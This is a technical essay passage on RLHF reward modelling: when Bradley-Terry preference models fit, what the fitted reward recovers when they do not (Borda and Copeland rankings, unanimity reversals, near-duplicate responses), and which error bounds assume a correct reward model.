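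Consider an oracle in which A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time. These preferences are rational and acyclic. But a 60% chance is odds of 1.5 to 1, and odds multiply under the Bradley-Terry model, so A should beat C with odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time instead of 60%. Thurstone's normal curve also implies 69%. Only a flat link function could reproduce the oracle, and it would make the size of a reward difference meaningless.

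One can also write the loop condition with products:

P(A ≻ B) P(B ≻ C) P(C ≻ A) = P(B ≻ A) P(C ≻ B) P(A ≻ C).

If one rater labels each pair once, the left side is the probability that the labels form the cycle A over B over C over A, and the right side is the probability of the opposite cycle. So a Bradley-Terry oracle can produce cyclic labels by chance, but both directions must be equally likely. In the example with three probabilities of 0.6, the probabilities are 14.4% and 9.6%.

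*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) connects this condition to Markov chains. In the chain, a walker on one response picks another at random and moves there with the probability that the new response beats the current one. In the long run, the walker makes each move as often as its reverse exactly when the oracle is a Bradley-Terry model. A chain with this property is called reversible, and the equality of products around a loop is Kolmogorov's criterion for reversibility.

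### Why averaging raters breaks the model

Even if every single rater follows the Bradley-Terry model, the population usually doesn't. Suppose that half the raters have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and that the other half are indifferent and choose at random. In the population,

P(A ≻ B) = P(B ≻ C) = ½ σ(1) + ½ · ½ = 0.616,

P(A ≻ C) = ½ σ(2) + ½ · ½ = 0.690.

Odds of 0.616 to 0.384 are about 1.60 to 1, and squaring them gives 2.56 to 1. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts that A is preferred to C 71.9% of the time, but the true figure is 69.0%. The loop condition applies to log-odds, while pooling raters averages their probabilities, and the log-odds of an average probability generally differ from the average of the log-odds.

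The problem in this example is minor because the original rewards still fit the population's preferences if the logistic curve is replaced with a flatter link function, F(t) = ¼ + ½ σ(t). Christiano and colleagues also flattened the logistic curve when they assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time.

Things get worse when raters disagree about the order. Let a third of raters have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, let another third have the same rewards for B, C and A, and let the rest have them for C, A and B. Each group is a perfect Bradley-Terry model. In the population, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability

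⅓ [ σ(1) + σ(1) + σ(−2) ] = 0.527.

Each rater satisfies the strongest assumption in the table, but their averaged preferences satisfy only the weakest. The same arithmetic applies to one person whose standards change from day to day, and perhaps to AI judges. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that some cycles in language models' choices arise because a model draws on several orderings, each coherent by itself, and pooling its answers mixes them.

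A reward's poor fit to the pooled oracle is weak evidence that any individual's preferences are hard to describe with a reward. The fit may be poor only because one reward represents several people.

### When winners and losers come from separate sources

The loop condition is about the oracle, but a developer has records of winners and losers. Pukdee and colleagues restate the condition in terms of q(x, y, y'), the probability that a record has prompt x, winner y and loser y'. They prove that the preferences in the data fit a Bradley-Terry model if and only if some positive function h satisfies

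q(x, y, y') / q(x, y', y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y')

for every pair in the data. The left side is the odds that y beats y'. Setting h = e^r turns the equation into the Bradley-Terry formula, so the proof takes only a few lines.

The more surprising part is what the theorem implies about how data are made. Suppose that the winner and the loser come from two separate distributions, p₊ and p₋, and that the draws are independent once the prompt is fixed. Then q is proportional to p₊(y | x) p₋(y' | x), the ratio above factorises, and the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly with

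r(x, y) = log[ p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) ].

For example, suppose a developer has a strong model write every winner and a weak model write every loser. The strong model produces A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the weak one with 20%, 30% and 50%. Among records that contain both A and B, A wins at odds of 3 to 1 (0.6 × 0.3 against 0.3 × 0.2). B beats C at 5 to 1, and A beats C at 15 to 1, which is 3 × 5, so the loop condition holds even though nobody compared the responses. The reward measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a response. A good fit to the Bradley-Terry model is therefore not evidence that the reward reflects what people value.

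Pukdee and colleagues also prove a converse, that if the preferences fit Bradley-Terry, one can construct independent winner and loser distributions that reproduce them. The losers are drawn from any distribution that covers all the responses, and the winners from the same distribution reweighted by e^r. The actual data may not have been generated this way. In ordinary RLHF, a model writes two responses and a rater picks one, so a strong loser suggests an even stronger winner. The two are therefore not independent, even if the rater follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

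So a lack of independence is only a warning sign. Pukdee and colleagues give the example of datasets in which someone edits a bad response to make the good one, which ties each winner to a particular loser. They also concede that independence is hard to test in high-dimensional data such as text.

### What remains undetermined when the condition holds

Even a perfect Bradley-Terry oracle determines the reward only up to an additive constant for each prompt. This constant doesn't harm the trained policy, but it prevents comparing scores across prompts. Scores of 5 for a poem and 2 for a proof don't mean that the poem is better, or that the model is better at poems.

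Gaps in the comparisons create a more harmful ambiguity. If raters compare short answers with short ones and long answers with long ones, but never a short answer with a long one, the data are compatible with any constant shift in reward between the two groups. This shift does affect the policy, because it determines whether the model writes short or long answers. In practice, the shift that the reward network learns comes from its architecture and training, not from the raters' choices.

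If the link function F is unknown, the scale of the reward is also arbitrary, because a steeper F can make up for smaller reward differences. Some methods can train a policy even when F is unknown.

### Matching the order instead of the probabilities

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, use a much easier test for whether a reward captures the oracle. The reward only has to score the majority's choice higher in every pair, whatever the size of the majority. They prove that if there are no exact ties, such a reward exists if and only if the oracle has no Condorcet cycle.

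A cycle rules out such a reward. Conversely, if there is no cycle, some response must be unbeaten. Otherwise, one could keep moving from each response to one that beats it and would eventually return to an earlier one, completing a cycle. We can give the unbeaten response the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the rest. The resulting scores agree with every majority.

Checking for cycles of three is enough, because any oracle with a longer cycle also has a cycle of three. Suppose a longer cycle contains responses A, B and C, where A beats B and B beats C. If C beats A, these three form a cycle. If A beats C, dropping B leaves a shorter cycle, and repeating the argument eventually gives a cycle of three.

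This theorem concerns only the order of the rewards, so it can't show that the Bradley-Terry model is correct. The oracle with three probabilities of 0.6 passes the test with rewards of 3, 2 and 1, but also with rewards of 300, 2 and 1. A policy trained with a KL penalty would behave very differently in the two cases, because it depends on the exponential of the differences between rewards. But a cycle is a more serious failure than a broken loop condition, because no link function can fix it.

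Liu and colleagues go on to argue that cycles are almost unavoidable. In their setup, m raters each rank all n responses. In the simplest version every ranking is equally likely. In the more general one, each response has a positive weight, and a rater fills the ranking from the top, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight among those that remain. If there are at least three raters and the weights stay between fixed bounds, the probability of a cycle in the majorities is at least

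1 − c₁ e^(−c₂ n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that don't depend on n. The chance of avoiding a cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows. They conclude that a reward will, with high probability, fail to capture human preferences.

Under the ranking model, the preferences of the whole population have no cycles. The probability that a rater ranks y above y' is λ / (λ + λ'), where λ and λ' are the weights of y and y'. This is the Bradley-Terry model, with the logarithm of the weight as the reward. The cycles in the theorem come from having only m raters and treating their majority as the truth. In the general version of the theorem, the constants depend on m.

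If A, B and C have weights of 2.25, 1.5 and 1, then A beats B and B beats C 60% of the time in the population. The majorities in a panel of three raters will form a cycle about 4% of the time, but in a panel of 1,001 the chance is below one in a million. RLHF theory usually defines the oracle by a rater drawn at random from the population, and the theorem gives no reason to expect cycles in that oracle.

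The growth in n also makes the result sound worse than it is. If the weights stay between fixed bounds as n grows, many responses must be nearly equal in quality, and a small panel will order those almost at random. A reward that gets such pairs wrong loses little. Under the theorem, a single cycle anywhere also counts as a failure. A hundred responses contain 161,700 triples, so an oracle with cycles in only one triple out of a thousand would still have about 160 cycles. A cycle doesn't always affect the best response, either. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle while a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote.

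The ranking model is too optimistic in another respect, because it assumes that raters share one set of weights and differ only by chance. Real raters also differ in taste, which can produce cycles that a larger panel won't remove. A classical result in voting theory shows that majorities don't cycle if people differ along one dimension, such as their ideal length for an answer, and like an answer less the further it is from their ideal. This guarantee doesn't hold when people differ along several dimensions. When Liu and colleagues drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, about 6% of the draws gave a cycle. That figure doesn't depend on panel size, but real disagreements are unlikely to be spread so evenly.

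Measured rates of intransitivity don't settle the matter either. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a large dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports transitivity violations of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 as judges. These rates are far from negligible, though well below the 25% that coin tosses would give. But they measure inconsistency in an AI judge's individual verdicts, not whether the true majority preferences of a human population form a cycle.

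### Testing whether a reward fits

A proper test of the Bradley-Terry model has to separate misfit from randomness in the labels. Makur and Singh's test uses k independent comparisons for each pair of n items. It estimates the squared distance between the true comparison probabilities and the nearest Bradley-Terry model, and rejects the model if the estimate is too large.

The squared distance involves P², so the test needs at least two labels per pair. If y wins Z of k comparisons, then

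Z(Z − 1) / ( k(k − 1) )

is an unbiased estimate of P², because it is the share of pairs of labels in which both favour y. With one label per pair there are no such pairs to count.

Makur and Singh show that the smallest average misfit across pairs that the test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk), where n is the number of items and k is the number of labels per pair. They also prove that no test can improve on this rate when the data cover every pair. Each pair provides little evidence, but a hundred items make thousands of pairs, so the test can detect a small average misfit even with few labels per pair. Quadrupling the labels per pair halves the detectable misfit. The theory does not give the constant of proportionality, so practitioners have to find the cutoff by simulation or by shuffling the data.

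The shuffling method uses the loop condition to test the Bradley-Terry model. It finds a cycle of recorded outcomes, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, and reverses each outcome. Under Bradley-Terry the two cycles are equally likely, so the shuffled data should look like the original. If the original data look unusual by comparison, the model is probably wrong.

A small misfit can still matter. Makur and Singh construct oracles whose distance from the Bradley-Terry model shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, about the limit of what the test can detect when k is fixed, but in which two items swap places depending on whether one ranks them by Bradley-Terry score or by average win rate. (The scores in this result come from the random walk described above. Minimising the logistic loss can give a different ranking.)

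*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) extended the approach to any link function specified in advance. The test fits scores to half the data and checks their predictions against the other half. Makur and Singh applied it to the LMSYS leaderboard, where people compare the answers of two chatbots. Among small groups of the most frequently compared chatbots, the test statistic exceeded the cutoff in only about 10% of random splits of the data, for both the logistic and the normal link function. With 21 chatbots, it exceeded the cutoff in around 60% of splits.

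This is some of the most direct evidence against a single score in comparisons of language models, but it has limits. The items are whole chatbots, and the results are pooled over many prompts and users. Pooled data can violate the model even when each rater follows it, so pooling could explain the misfit. The test also treated "A shown first" and "B shown first" as separate comparisons but used the same scores for both, so a preference for the first answer would count as misfit. Larger groups also give the test more power, which may account for part of the rise.

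Typical RLHF datasets can't be tested like this. If a prompt has only two responses, there are no loops. The oracle has one free number and so does the reward difference, so some reward fits perfectly whatever the raters do. Constraints appear only because one network has to score responses to many prompts, and a poor fit could then come from the network rather than the raters' preferences. Collecting rankings of several responses, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, creates loops but hides cycles, since a rater can't record a cycle when putting responses in order. A useful test would need at least three responses per prompt, compared pair by pair, with several independent labels for each pair.

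### Why 70% accuracy is not evidence of misfit

Since proper tests are rare, people fall back on accuracy, as Ye and colleagues do when they cite the roughly 70% accuracy of reward models against Bradley-Terry. But disagreement among raters limits what any predictor can achieve. The highest possible accuracy on single labels is

E[ max( P(y ≻ y'), P(y' ≻ y) ) ],

averaged over the pairs in the test set. If every true probability is 0.7, the maximum is 70%.

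If two raters label each pair independently and agree a fraction a of the time, this ceiling lies between a and ½ + √( (a − ½) / 2 ). It is lowest when raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and highest when the level of disagreement is the same on every pair. With the 63% agreement found in MT-Bench, the ceiling is between 63% and 75%, so a reward model with 70% accuracy on such data could be close to the ceiling.

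High accuracy wouldn't prove a good fit either, because accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score. Liu and colleagues' theorem shows that some reward achieves the maximum possible accuracy whenever there are no cycles. On the oracle with three probabilities of 0.6, rewards in the right order achieve the maximum of 60%, so accuracy doesn't reveal that the oracle violates the loop condition. Even a cycle lowers accuracy less than one might expect. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, a reward can get two of the three majorities right, for an accuracy of 53% instead of 60%.

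A fairer comparison is between a reward model and a pairwise model, which reads both responses and predicts the preference directly. Ye and colleagues trained both kinds from the same starting models on the same data and evaluated them on RewardBench, a standard test set. The two kinds scored within two points of each other on chat and safety. On reasoning, the pairwise model scored 80.7% and the reward model 74.2% with the smaller starting model, and 94.8% and 87.8% with the larger.

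These gains don't show that a reward can't represent the preferences. Each RewardBench item has one preferred and one rejected response to a prompt, so some assignment of scores would get every item right. The pairwise model probably does better because its task is easier, since it can compare two solutions at the step where they diverge instead of scoring each one alone. Testing whether the reward is inadequate would require comparing the win probabilities it predicts with the observed win rates on pairs that many people have labelled.

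## What the fitted reward recovers when no reward fits

Minimising the logistic loss yields a learned reward whether or not a latent reward exists. A small example helps to work out what that reward means. Take one prompt with three possible responses, and suppose that

P(A ≻ B) = 0.55, P(A ≻ C) = 0.55, P(B ≻ C) = 0.95.

Raters with ordinary rankings can produce these numbers. Suppose 50% of them rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, 5% rank them A, C, B, and 45% rank them B, C, A. A is divisive, since 55% of raters like it best and the rest like it least. B is solid, since only 5% put it last, and C is weak, since no one puts it first.

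A beats both B and C, so it is the Condorcet winner, and there is no majority cycle. But no reward fits under any link function, because A beats B yet beats C by a smaller margin than B does.

### The fit as a projection

Suppose that raters label the pair y, y' a very large number of times. Write p for the true probability P(y ≻ y') and s for the reward model's prediction, σ(r(y) − r(y')). The average logistic loss on this pair is

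−p log s − (1 − p) log(1 − s).

This splits into two parts, H(p) + KL(p ‖ s), where

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

KL(p ‖ s) = p log(p / s) + (1 − p) log( (1 − p) / (1 − s) ).

The entropy H(p) measures how unpredictable the labels are and does not depend on the reward. The KL divergence, also used as the penalty in RLHF training, here compares the true and predicted distributions over a binary label, and is zero only when they are equal.

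Averaging over pairs, with each pair weighted by its share μ of the comparisons, gives

L(r) = constant + Σ μ(y, y') KL( P(y ≻ y') ‖ σ(r(y) − r(y')) ).

Pukdee and colleagues prove this decomposition for any distribution of comparison records. It means that training looks for the Bradley-Terry model closest to the oracle, much as one drops a perpendicular from a point to the nearest spot on a plane. If the oracle already lies on the plane, the distance is zero and the fit recovers its probabilities for every pair that raters compare. If it lies off the plane, the nearest spot depends on how one measures distance, and the weights μ are part of the measure. An oracle alone therefore doesn't determine a best reward, even with unlimited data. One also has to know which pairs the raters saw. (DPO minimises the same loss, so it is a projection too, but onto the smaller set of rewards that its policy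 can express.)

A developer can't tell from the loss alone that the model is misspecified. In the example, if raters see the three pairs equally often, the lowest achievable loss is 0.595. About 0.525 of this comes from the randomness of the labels and 0.070 from the misfit, but the developer sees only the total, which could also come from a Bradley-Terry oracle with slightly noisier raters.

### The score equation

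Now let every response have its own freely adjustable reward, and look for the minimum. When r(y) − r(y') grows, the loss on the pair changes at the rate s − p, the predicted probability minus the true one. At the minimum, these rates must cancel for each response, so

Σ μ(y, y') σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y')) = Σ μ(y, y') P(y ≻ y'),

where both sums run over the opponents y' of y. Statisticians call the derivative of a log-likelihood the score, hence the name *score equation*. If we divide both sides by the share of comparisons that involve y, the left side is the win rate that the reward model predicts for y and the right side is its true win rate. The fit therefore gets every response's overall win rate right, while its probabilities for individual pairs can be badly wrong. The loss is convex in the rewards, so any solution of these equations is a global minimum.

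If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards are 0 for A, 0.44 for B and −0.89 for C. B ranks first, although A beats both B and C. If raters compare A with B ten times as often as they compare the other pairs, the rewards become 0, −0.12 and −1.16, and A ranks first.

| Pair | True probability | Fit with equal sampling | Fit with A and B compared ten times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
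| A ≻ B | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| A ≻ C | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| B ≻ C | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

Under equal sampling, each of the three probabilities is wrong by 0.16. The errors are equal in size because the score equation requires the fitted model to match the win rates of A, B and C. The model underestimates A against B, so it must overestimate A against C by the same amount to match A's win rate. It must then underestimate B against C to match C's win rate. These errors form a cycle that no adjustment of the rewards can remove.

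When raters compare A and B ten times as often as the other pairs, an error on that pair counts ten times as much. That error shrinks to 0.02, and the errors on the other two pairs grow to 0.21. The fitted order of A and B switches when raters compare them exactly four times as often as the other pairs, even though the raters' preferences stay the same.

### Why free rewards rank responses by Borda score

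In many pipelines one model writes both responses in a pair. Each is then an independent draw from the same distribution, D, and the share of comparisons between y and z is proportional to D(y) D(z). The factor D(y) appears on both sides of the score equation for y and cancels, which leaves

Σ D(z) σ(r̂(y) − r̂(z)) = Σ D(z) P(y ≻ z).

(The sums can include z = y if we count a response drawn against itself as a tie, since this adds the same amount to both sides.) The right side is the probability that y beats a random draw from D, which is its Borda score. The left side depends on y only through its reward. Call it f(r̂(y)), where

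f(t) = Σ D(z) σ(t − r̂(z)).

Every response is compared with the same responses, so f is the same function for all of them. It is also strictly increasing, because σ is. Therefore, one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The Borda score is named after a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. Under equal sampling, the scores in the example are 0.53 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.33 for C. B comes first because it nearly always beats C, which outweighs its narrow loss to A.

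If the model writes A and B each ten times as often as C, then A and B are compared with each other ten times as often as either is compared with C. The Borda scores are then 0.53 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.26 for C. B therefore ranks first only if C appears often enough in the comparisons. If a better model rarely writes anything as weak as C, fresh comparisons from the same raters would put A first.

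The theorem requires the two responses to be independent before anyone labels them. This differs from independence between winners and losers, which guarantees that a Bradley-Terry model fits. The theorem's condition fails if, for example, a dataset pairs strong answers with strong ones and weak answers with weak ones. The score equation still holds, but each response has its own set of opponents, so a 50% win rate against strong answers earns a higher reward than a 50% win rate against weak ones. Zermelo wanted this correction for opponents' strength, and it works well when the Bradley-Terry model is right. When the model is wrong, the estimates of opponents' strength are distorted too.

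Halpern and colleagues trace the score equation to Zermelo's 1929 paper. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Lester Ford in 1957. Henry Daniels restated it in 1969 and Thomas Jech in 1983. All of them assumed that a Bradley-Terry model had generated the results. In 2009, Lowell Anderson and colleagues stated the link with Borda's rule in nearly its present form. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell brought it to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), and they credit Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal with similar results from 2014.

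Siththaranjan and colleagues define hidden context as anything that influences a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instruction the rater was following. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters judged some comparisons on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both has no input showing which standard applied to each label. The Borda theorem covers all such cases, because pooling over hidden context produces another oracle.

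B overtakes A because Borda's rule tends to favour broad acceptability over strong but divided support. Halpern and colleagues describe the winner as a consensus or compromise response, and they note the classic complaint that the rule rewards blandness. People may reasonably disagree about whether B is the better answer to give. The comparisons can't show whether it makes people better off on average, because they don't record how much anyone cares. Borda's rule follows from the loss function and the way the pairs were drawn, without the developer having chosen it.

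Borda's rule is also easy to manipulate, and Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. In the example with equal sampling, the raters who rank A, B, C want A to win. If enough of them falsely claim to prefer C to B, they lower B's Borda score but not A's. Just over 30% of all raters would have to do this for A to come first.

### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

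In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works as well as it does when the fitted reward can fail to put the Condorcet winner first. They argue that this seemingly serious fault depends on having several labels per pair. In practice, they say, only one rater labels each pair because a second label would double the cost, so every recorded share of wins is 0 or 1.

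With these values in the score equation and every pair compared once, a response's true win rate is the number of opponents it beats divided by the number it faces. The reward therefore ranks responses by how many opponents they beat, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. A response that beats every other comes first. Xiao and colleagues also prove that if the labels agree with some ranking of all the responses, the fit reproduces that ranking.

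A developer with several labels per pair can get the same result by replacing them with a single majority label. In the example, A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, so A has two wins, B has one and C has none, and A ranks first. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems already reduce labels to majority votes before training. Xiao and colleagues recommend the practice. They acknowledge that the good behaviour with single labels is "largely incidental", because the reason for collecting only one label per pair is to save money.

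Majority labels discard the size of each majority. A's 55% majority over B and B's 95% majority over C produce the same label, so the reward model cannot distinguish a close call from near-unanimity. This affects the trained policy, which depends on the differences between rewards as well as their order.

The differences also stop being well defined when response A wins all of its recorded comparisons. The score equation then requires a predicted win rate of 100%, but the logistic function never reaches 1, so raising A's reward always lowers the loss and the fit has no finite solution. This happens whenever the labels are transitive, because the top response never loses. The plain logistic loss therefore has no minimum whenever the Copeland rule finds a Condorcet winner.

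The usual fix is to add a penalty on large rewards, such as (λ/2) Σ r(y)². Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, derive the resulting score equation, in which the true win rate equals the predicted win rate plus a term proportional to λ r̂(y). The right side still increases with the reward, so the fitted reward still ranks responses by Borda score, or by number of wins if the labels are majority votes. But λ now determines the size of the gaps. With the three majority labels in the example, A leads B by about 1.8 if λ is 0.1 and by about 3.4 if λ is 0.01. The reward model predicts that A beats B 85% of the time in the first case and 97% in the second, while the true rate is 55%.

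Single labels may also identify a winner other than the oracle's. If one rater labels each of the three pairs once, B wins both its comparisons 43% of the time, while A wins both of its own only 30% of the time. C does so 2% of the time, and in the remaining quarter of cases the labels form a cycle. Majority votes need large panels to do much better. Even with 101 raters per pair, the majority would favour A over B only about 84% of the time.

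A reward network also doesn't treat each prompt separately. Suppose it trains on thousands of similar prompts, each with a divisive answer, a solid one and a weak one, and with one label per pair of answers. If the network gives similar answers similar scores, the labels average out to 0.55 and 0.95 again, and the fitted reward again ranks the solid answer first. The Copeland result describes a network that can fit each label individually, while the Borda result describes one that generalises across them. Developers want reward models to generalise, so the Borda result is probably the better guide to what they get from single labels.

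### Unanimous preferences and shared parameters

Free rewards at least respect unanimity. If every rater has a consistent ranking and prefers y to y', then anyone who prefers y' to a third response z also prefers y to z. So y does at least as well as y' against every other response, and its Borda score is higher.

A real reward model can't adjust each score separately, because all its scores come from the same parameters. The simplest version takes a fixed list of features φ(y) for each response and learns one weight per feature, so that r(y) = θ · φ(y). In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that a fitted reward of this kind can reverse a unanimous preference, even when every rater's own preferences are linear in the same features. This holds for the logistic loss and a wide class of other convex losses.

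To see how this happens, call the first feature length and the second accuracy, and place three responses at

a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1), c = (0, 0).

Suppose 60% of raters value length and accuracy equally and so rank a above b above c. The other 40% care only about brevity and rank c above b above a. Under the oracle, a then beats b, b beats c, and a beats c, each 60% of the time. The best-fitting rewards for a, b and c are equally spaced, at about 0.54, 0.27 and 0. The only weights that produce these rewards are 0.27 for length and 0 for accuracy.

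Now add a near-copy of each response. The copies of a and b are shorter by a tiny amount ε, and the copy of c is

c' = (−ε, 2ε),

which is slightly shorter and slightly more accurate than c. Both groups prefer c' to c. But if ε is small, the copies barely change the fit, and a reward that pays for length and ignores accuracy ranks c above c'. With ε = 0.01, the fitted weights are about 0.26 and 0.02, and the unanimous preference still comes out reversed. (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out a slip in the original proof, which one can correct. Placing c' at these coordinates is one way to do it.)

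The score equation explains the failure. With free rewards there is one condition for each response. With a linear reward there is only one condition for each feature,

Σ μ(y, y') [ σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y')) − P(y ≻ y') ] ( φ(y) − φ(y') ) = 0,

which multiplies each error by the difference in features. In the example, two conditions take the place of six. The features of c' and c hardly differ, so an error on that pair adds almost nothing to the sum, however unanimous the raters are.

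In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain that where raters disagree, the loss penalizes large reward gaps in either direction, which limits how large the weights can grow. Comparisons between very different responses, or of a kind that comes up often, then have the most influence on the fitted weights. They also show that an explicit cap on the size of the weights can reverse a preference even with a single, perfectly consistent rater.

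Hollender and Kraiczy show that the failure can still occur when the reward is a more flexible function, either a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters. For each class of reward models, they construct a dataset on which the failure occurs, and the dataset grows with the class. Their construction for polynomials of degree 10 needs 112 responses. A sufficiently flexible model would match the unanimous preference in any one of these datasets, so the result doesn't show that large reward models often make such mistakes. Halpern and colleagues also note that many developers train the features along with the final layer, which the linear analysis leaves out.

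Majority labels don't solve this problem either. Ge and colleagues show that a linear reward fitted to these labels follows the majority ranking whenever some linear reward can express it. However, they prove that no rule that chooses a linear reward using only the majority preference in each pair can guarantee unanimity. Their alternative builds a ranking from the top. At each step, it chooses the response with the most majority wins from those that some linear reward could put next without reversing a unanimous preference. This method satisfies both requirements, but it assumes that each rater's preferences are linear in the features.

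Other remedies change the data. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the differences between compared responses point equally often in every direction and all have the same length. No kind of difference is then too rare or too small to affect the fit. The reward can still reverse majority preferences. A developer can't build such a dataset exactly, but the result suggests adding comparisons between responses that differ in ways the existing pairs rarely do.

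Comparing a neglected pair more often also helps. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* that adding a comparison in which y beats z, with a very small weight, never narrows y's lead over z in the nearby best fit, even when the model is misspecified. In the example with ε = 0.01, comparing c' with c about five times as often as the other pairs is enough to put c' ahead. The guarantee covers only the gap between the two responses, so y's own score can fall if z's falls further.

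Nasipuri and colleagues instead let each response's score deviate from a linear reward, and look for the smallest total deviation that satisfies every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as the cycles allow. These deviations don't help score responses that nobody has compared, so a second version also penalises the linear part for each preference it violates. On a dataset with labels from individual raters, the resulting linear reward violated about 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, though most of the violations remained.

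Large groups of raters are rarely unanimous, which limits how often this problem arises. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that it matters more when the "raters" are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic in which a model judges responses against such a list. There, a response that is both less helpful and more harmful than another could get the higher reward.

### Near-duplicate responses

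Language models often word the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions in a dataset reflects how responses were sampled and filtered as much as what people prefer. But each version counts as a separate opponent in the Borda score, so the number of versions affects the reward.

In the example with A, B and C, where every pair is sampled equally, B ranks first. This changes if the dataset contains eight paraphrases of B instead of one, and raters find them equally good. A beats each paraphrase 55% of the time, so it now has many more opponents that it narrowly beats, while each paraphrase's easy wins against C make up a smaller part of its record. A's Borda score is now 0.545 and each paraphrase's is 0.540, so A ranks first.

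Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit is not what they call robust to approximate clones. A method is robust in this sense if the change in rewards from adding a response can be made arbitrarily small by making that response similar enough to an existing one. In a case study, they trained reward models to score answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and simulated three types of rater, which differed in how much they valued food, art and romance. Descriptions of romance had the highest average reward with the original data, but descriptions of art did after the team added near-duplicates.

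Their remedy gives less weight to responses that have close neighbours. It represents each response y as a point in space, and the weight w(y) is the share of the space closer to that point than to any other response in the dataset. It multiplies the loss for each pair by w(y) w(y'). For example, three responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the last one is added at (0.9, 1), the original's weight falls to 0.025 and the copy gets 0.395. Together they have 0.42, only slightly more than the original had alone, and the weights of the other two change little.

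The weighted fit still satisfies a score equation, with w in place of the sampling frequencies, so it ranks responses by a weighted Borda score in which a cluster of paraphrases counts roughly as one response. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this weighting makes the rewards robust to approximate clones, provided raters' rewards vary smoothly across the space. In the Paris experiment, adding the duplicates hardly changed the average rewards for the three topics.

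The experiment used a single prompt and simulated raters, and Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how common the problem is. The theory also assumes that raters compare every pair of responses often enough to reveal the true probabilities, whereas a typical dataset compares each response once.

The weights also need justification, because they depend on how one represents text as points and on which region counts as the space of possible responses. Two answers that are close by one measure may differ in the one fact that matters. A response far from all the others gets a large weight even if no model would ever write it again. Weighting by sampling frequency has the opposite problem because it gives the most weight to whatever the current model repeats. The score equation holds for either choice of weights, and the raters' preferences don't determine which one is right.

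## Which guarantees depend on the reward model being correct

Developers fit a reward in order to train a policy, so errors in the reward matter only through their effect on that policy. Theorists have proved bounds on how much worse that policy can be than the best one. Almost all of these bounds assume that a latent reward exists and that the reward model can express it. If either assumption is false, some of the possible error remains no matter how many comparisons the developer collects.

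### A representative guarantee

One of the more general results comes from Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. It concerns learning from a fixed set of comparisons. For prompts and responses, their theorem assumes that:

- A latent reward r* generates the labels through a known link function F, so that P(y ≻ y' | x) = F(r*(x, y) − r*(x, y')). With the logistic link this is the Bradley-Terry model.
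- r* is one of the rewards that the reward model can express. Theorists call this realisability.
- All of these rewards lie between 0 and a known maximum R.
- The comparisons are independent of each other, and they cover the responses of a target policy, which can be the best policy.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the average latent reward of the trained policy then falls short of the target's by at most

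c · √C · κ · √( log(N/δ) / n ).

Here n is the number of comparisons, and quadrupling it halves the bound. c is a universal constant. N is the number of meaningfully different rewards the model can express, and for a reward that is linear in d features, log N is roughly proportional to d. C measures coverage and is large if the target policy often produces responses that are rare in the data. κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the link function.

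Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, had already proved a bound of this kind for linear rewards under the Bradley-Terry model. They also showed that no method can improve on the bound's dependence on coverage and on √(d/n) by more than a constant factor, so any method needs coverage in this setting.

Such bounds show how the error scales, but they are too loose to predict its size. With 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, √(d/n) is about 0.2. The logistic function's slope is never more than ¼, so κ is at least 4. Their product is then at least 0.8 before accounting for coverage, which rules out very little if rewards run from 0 to 1.

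### How reward error becomes lost reward

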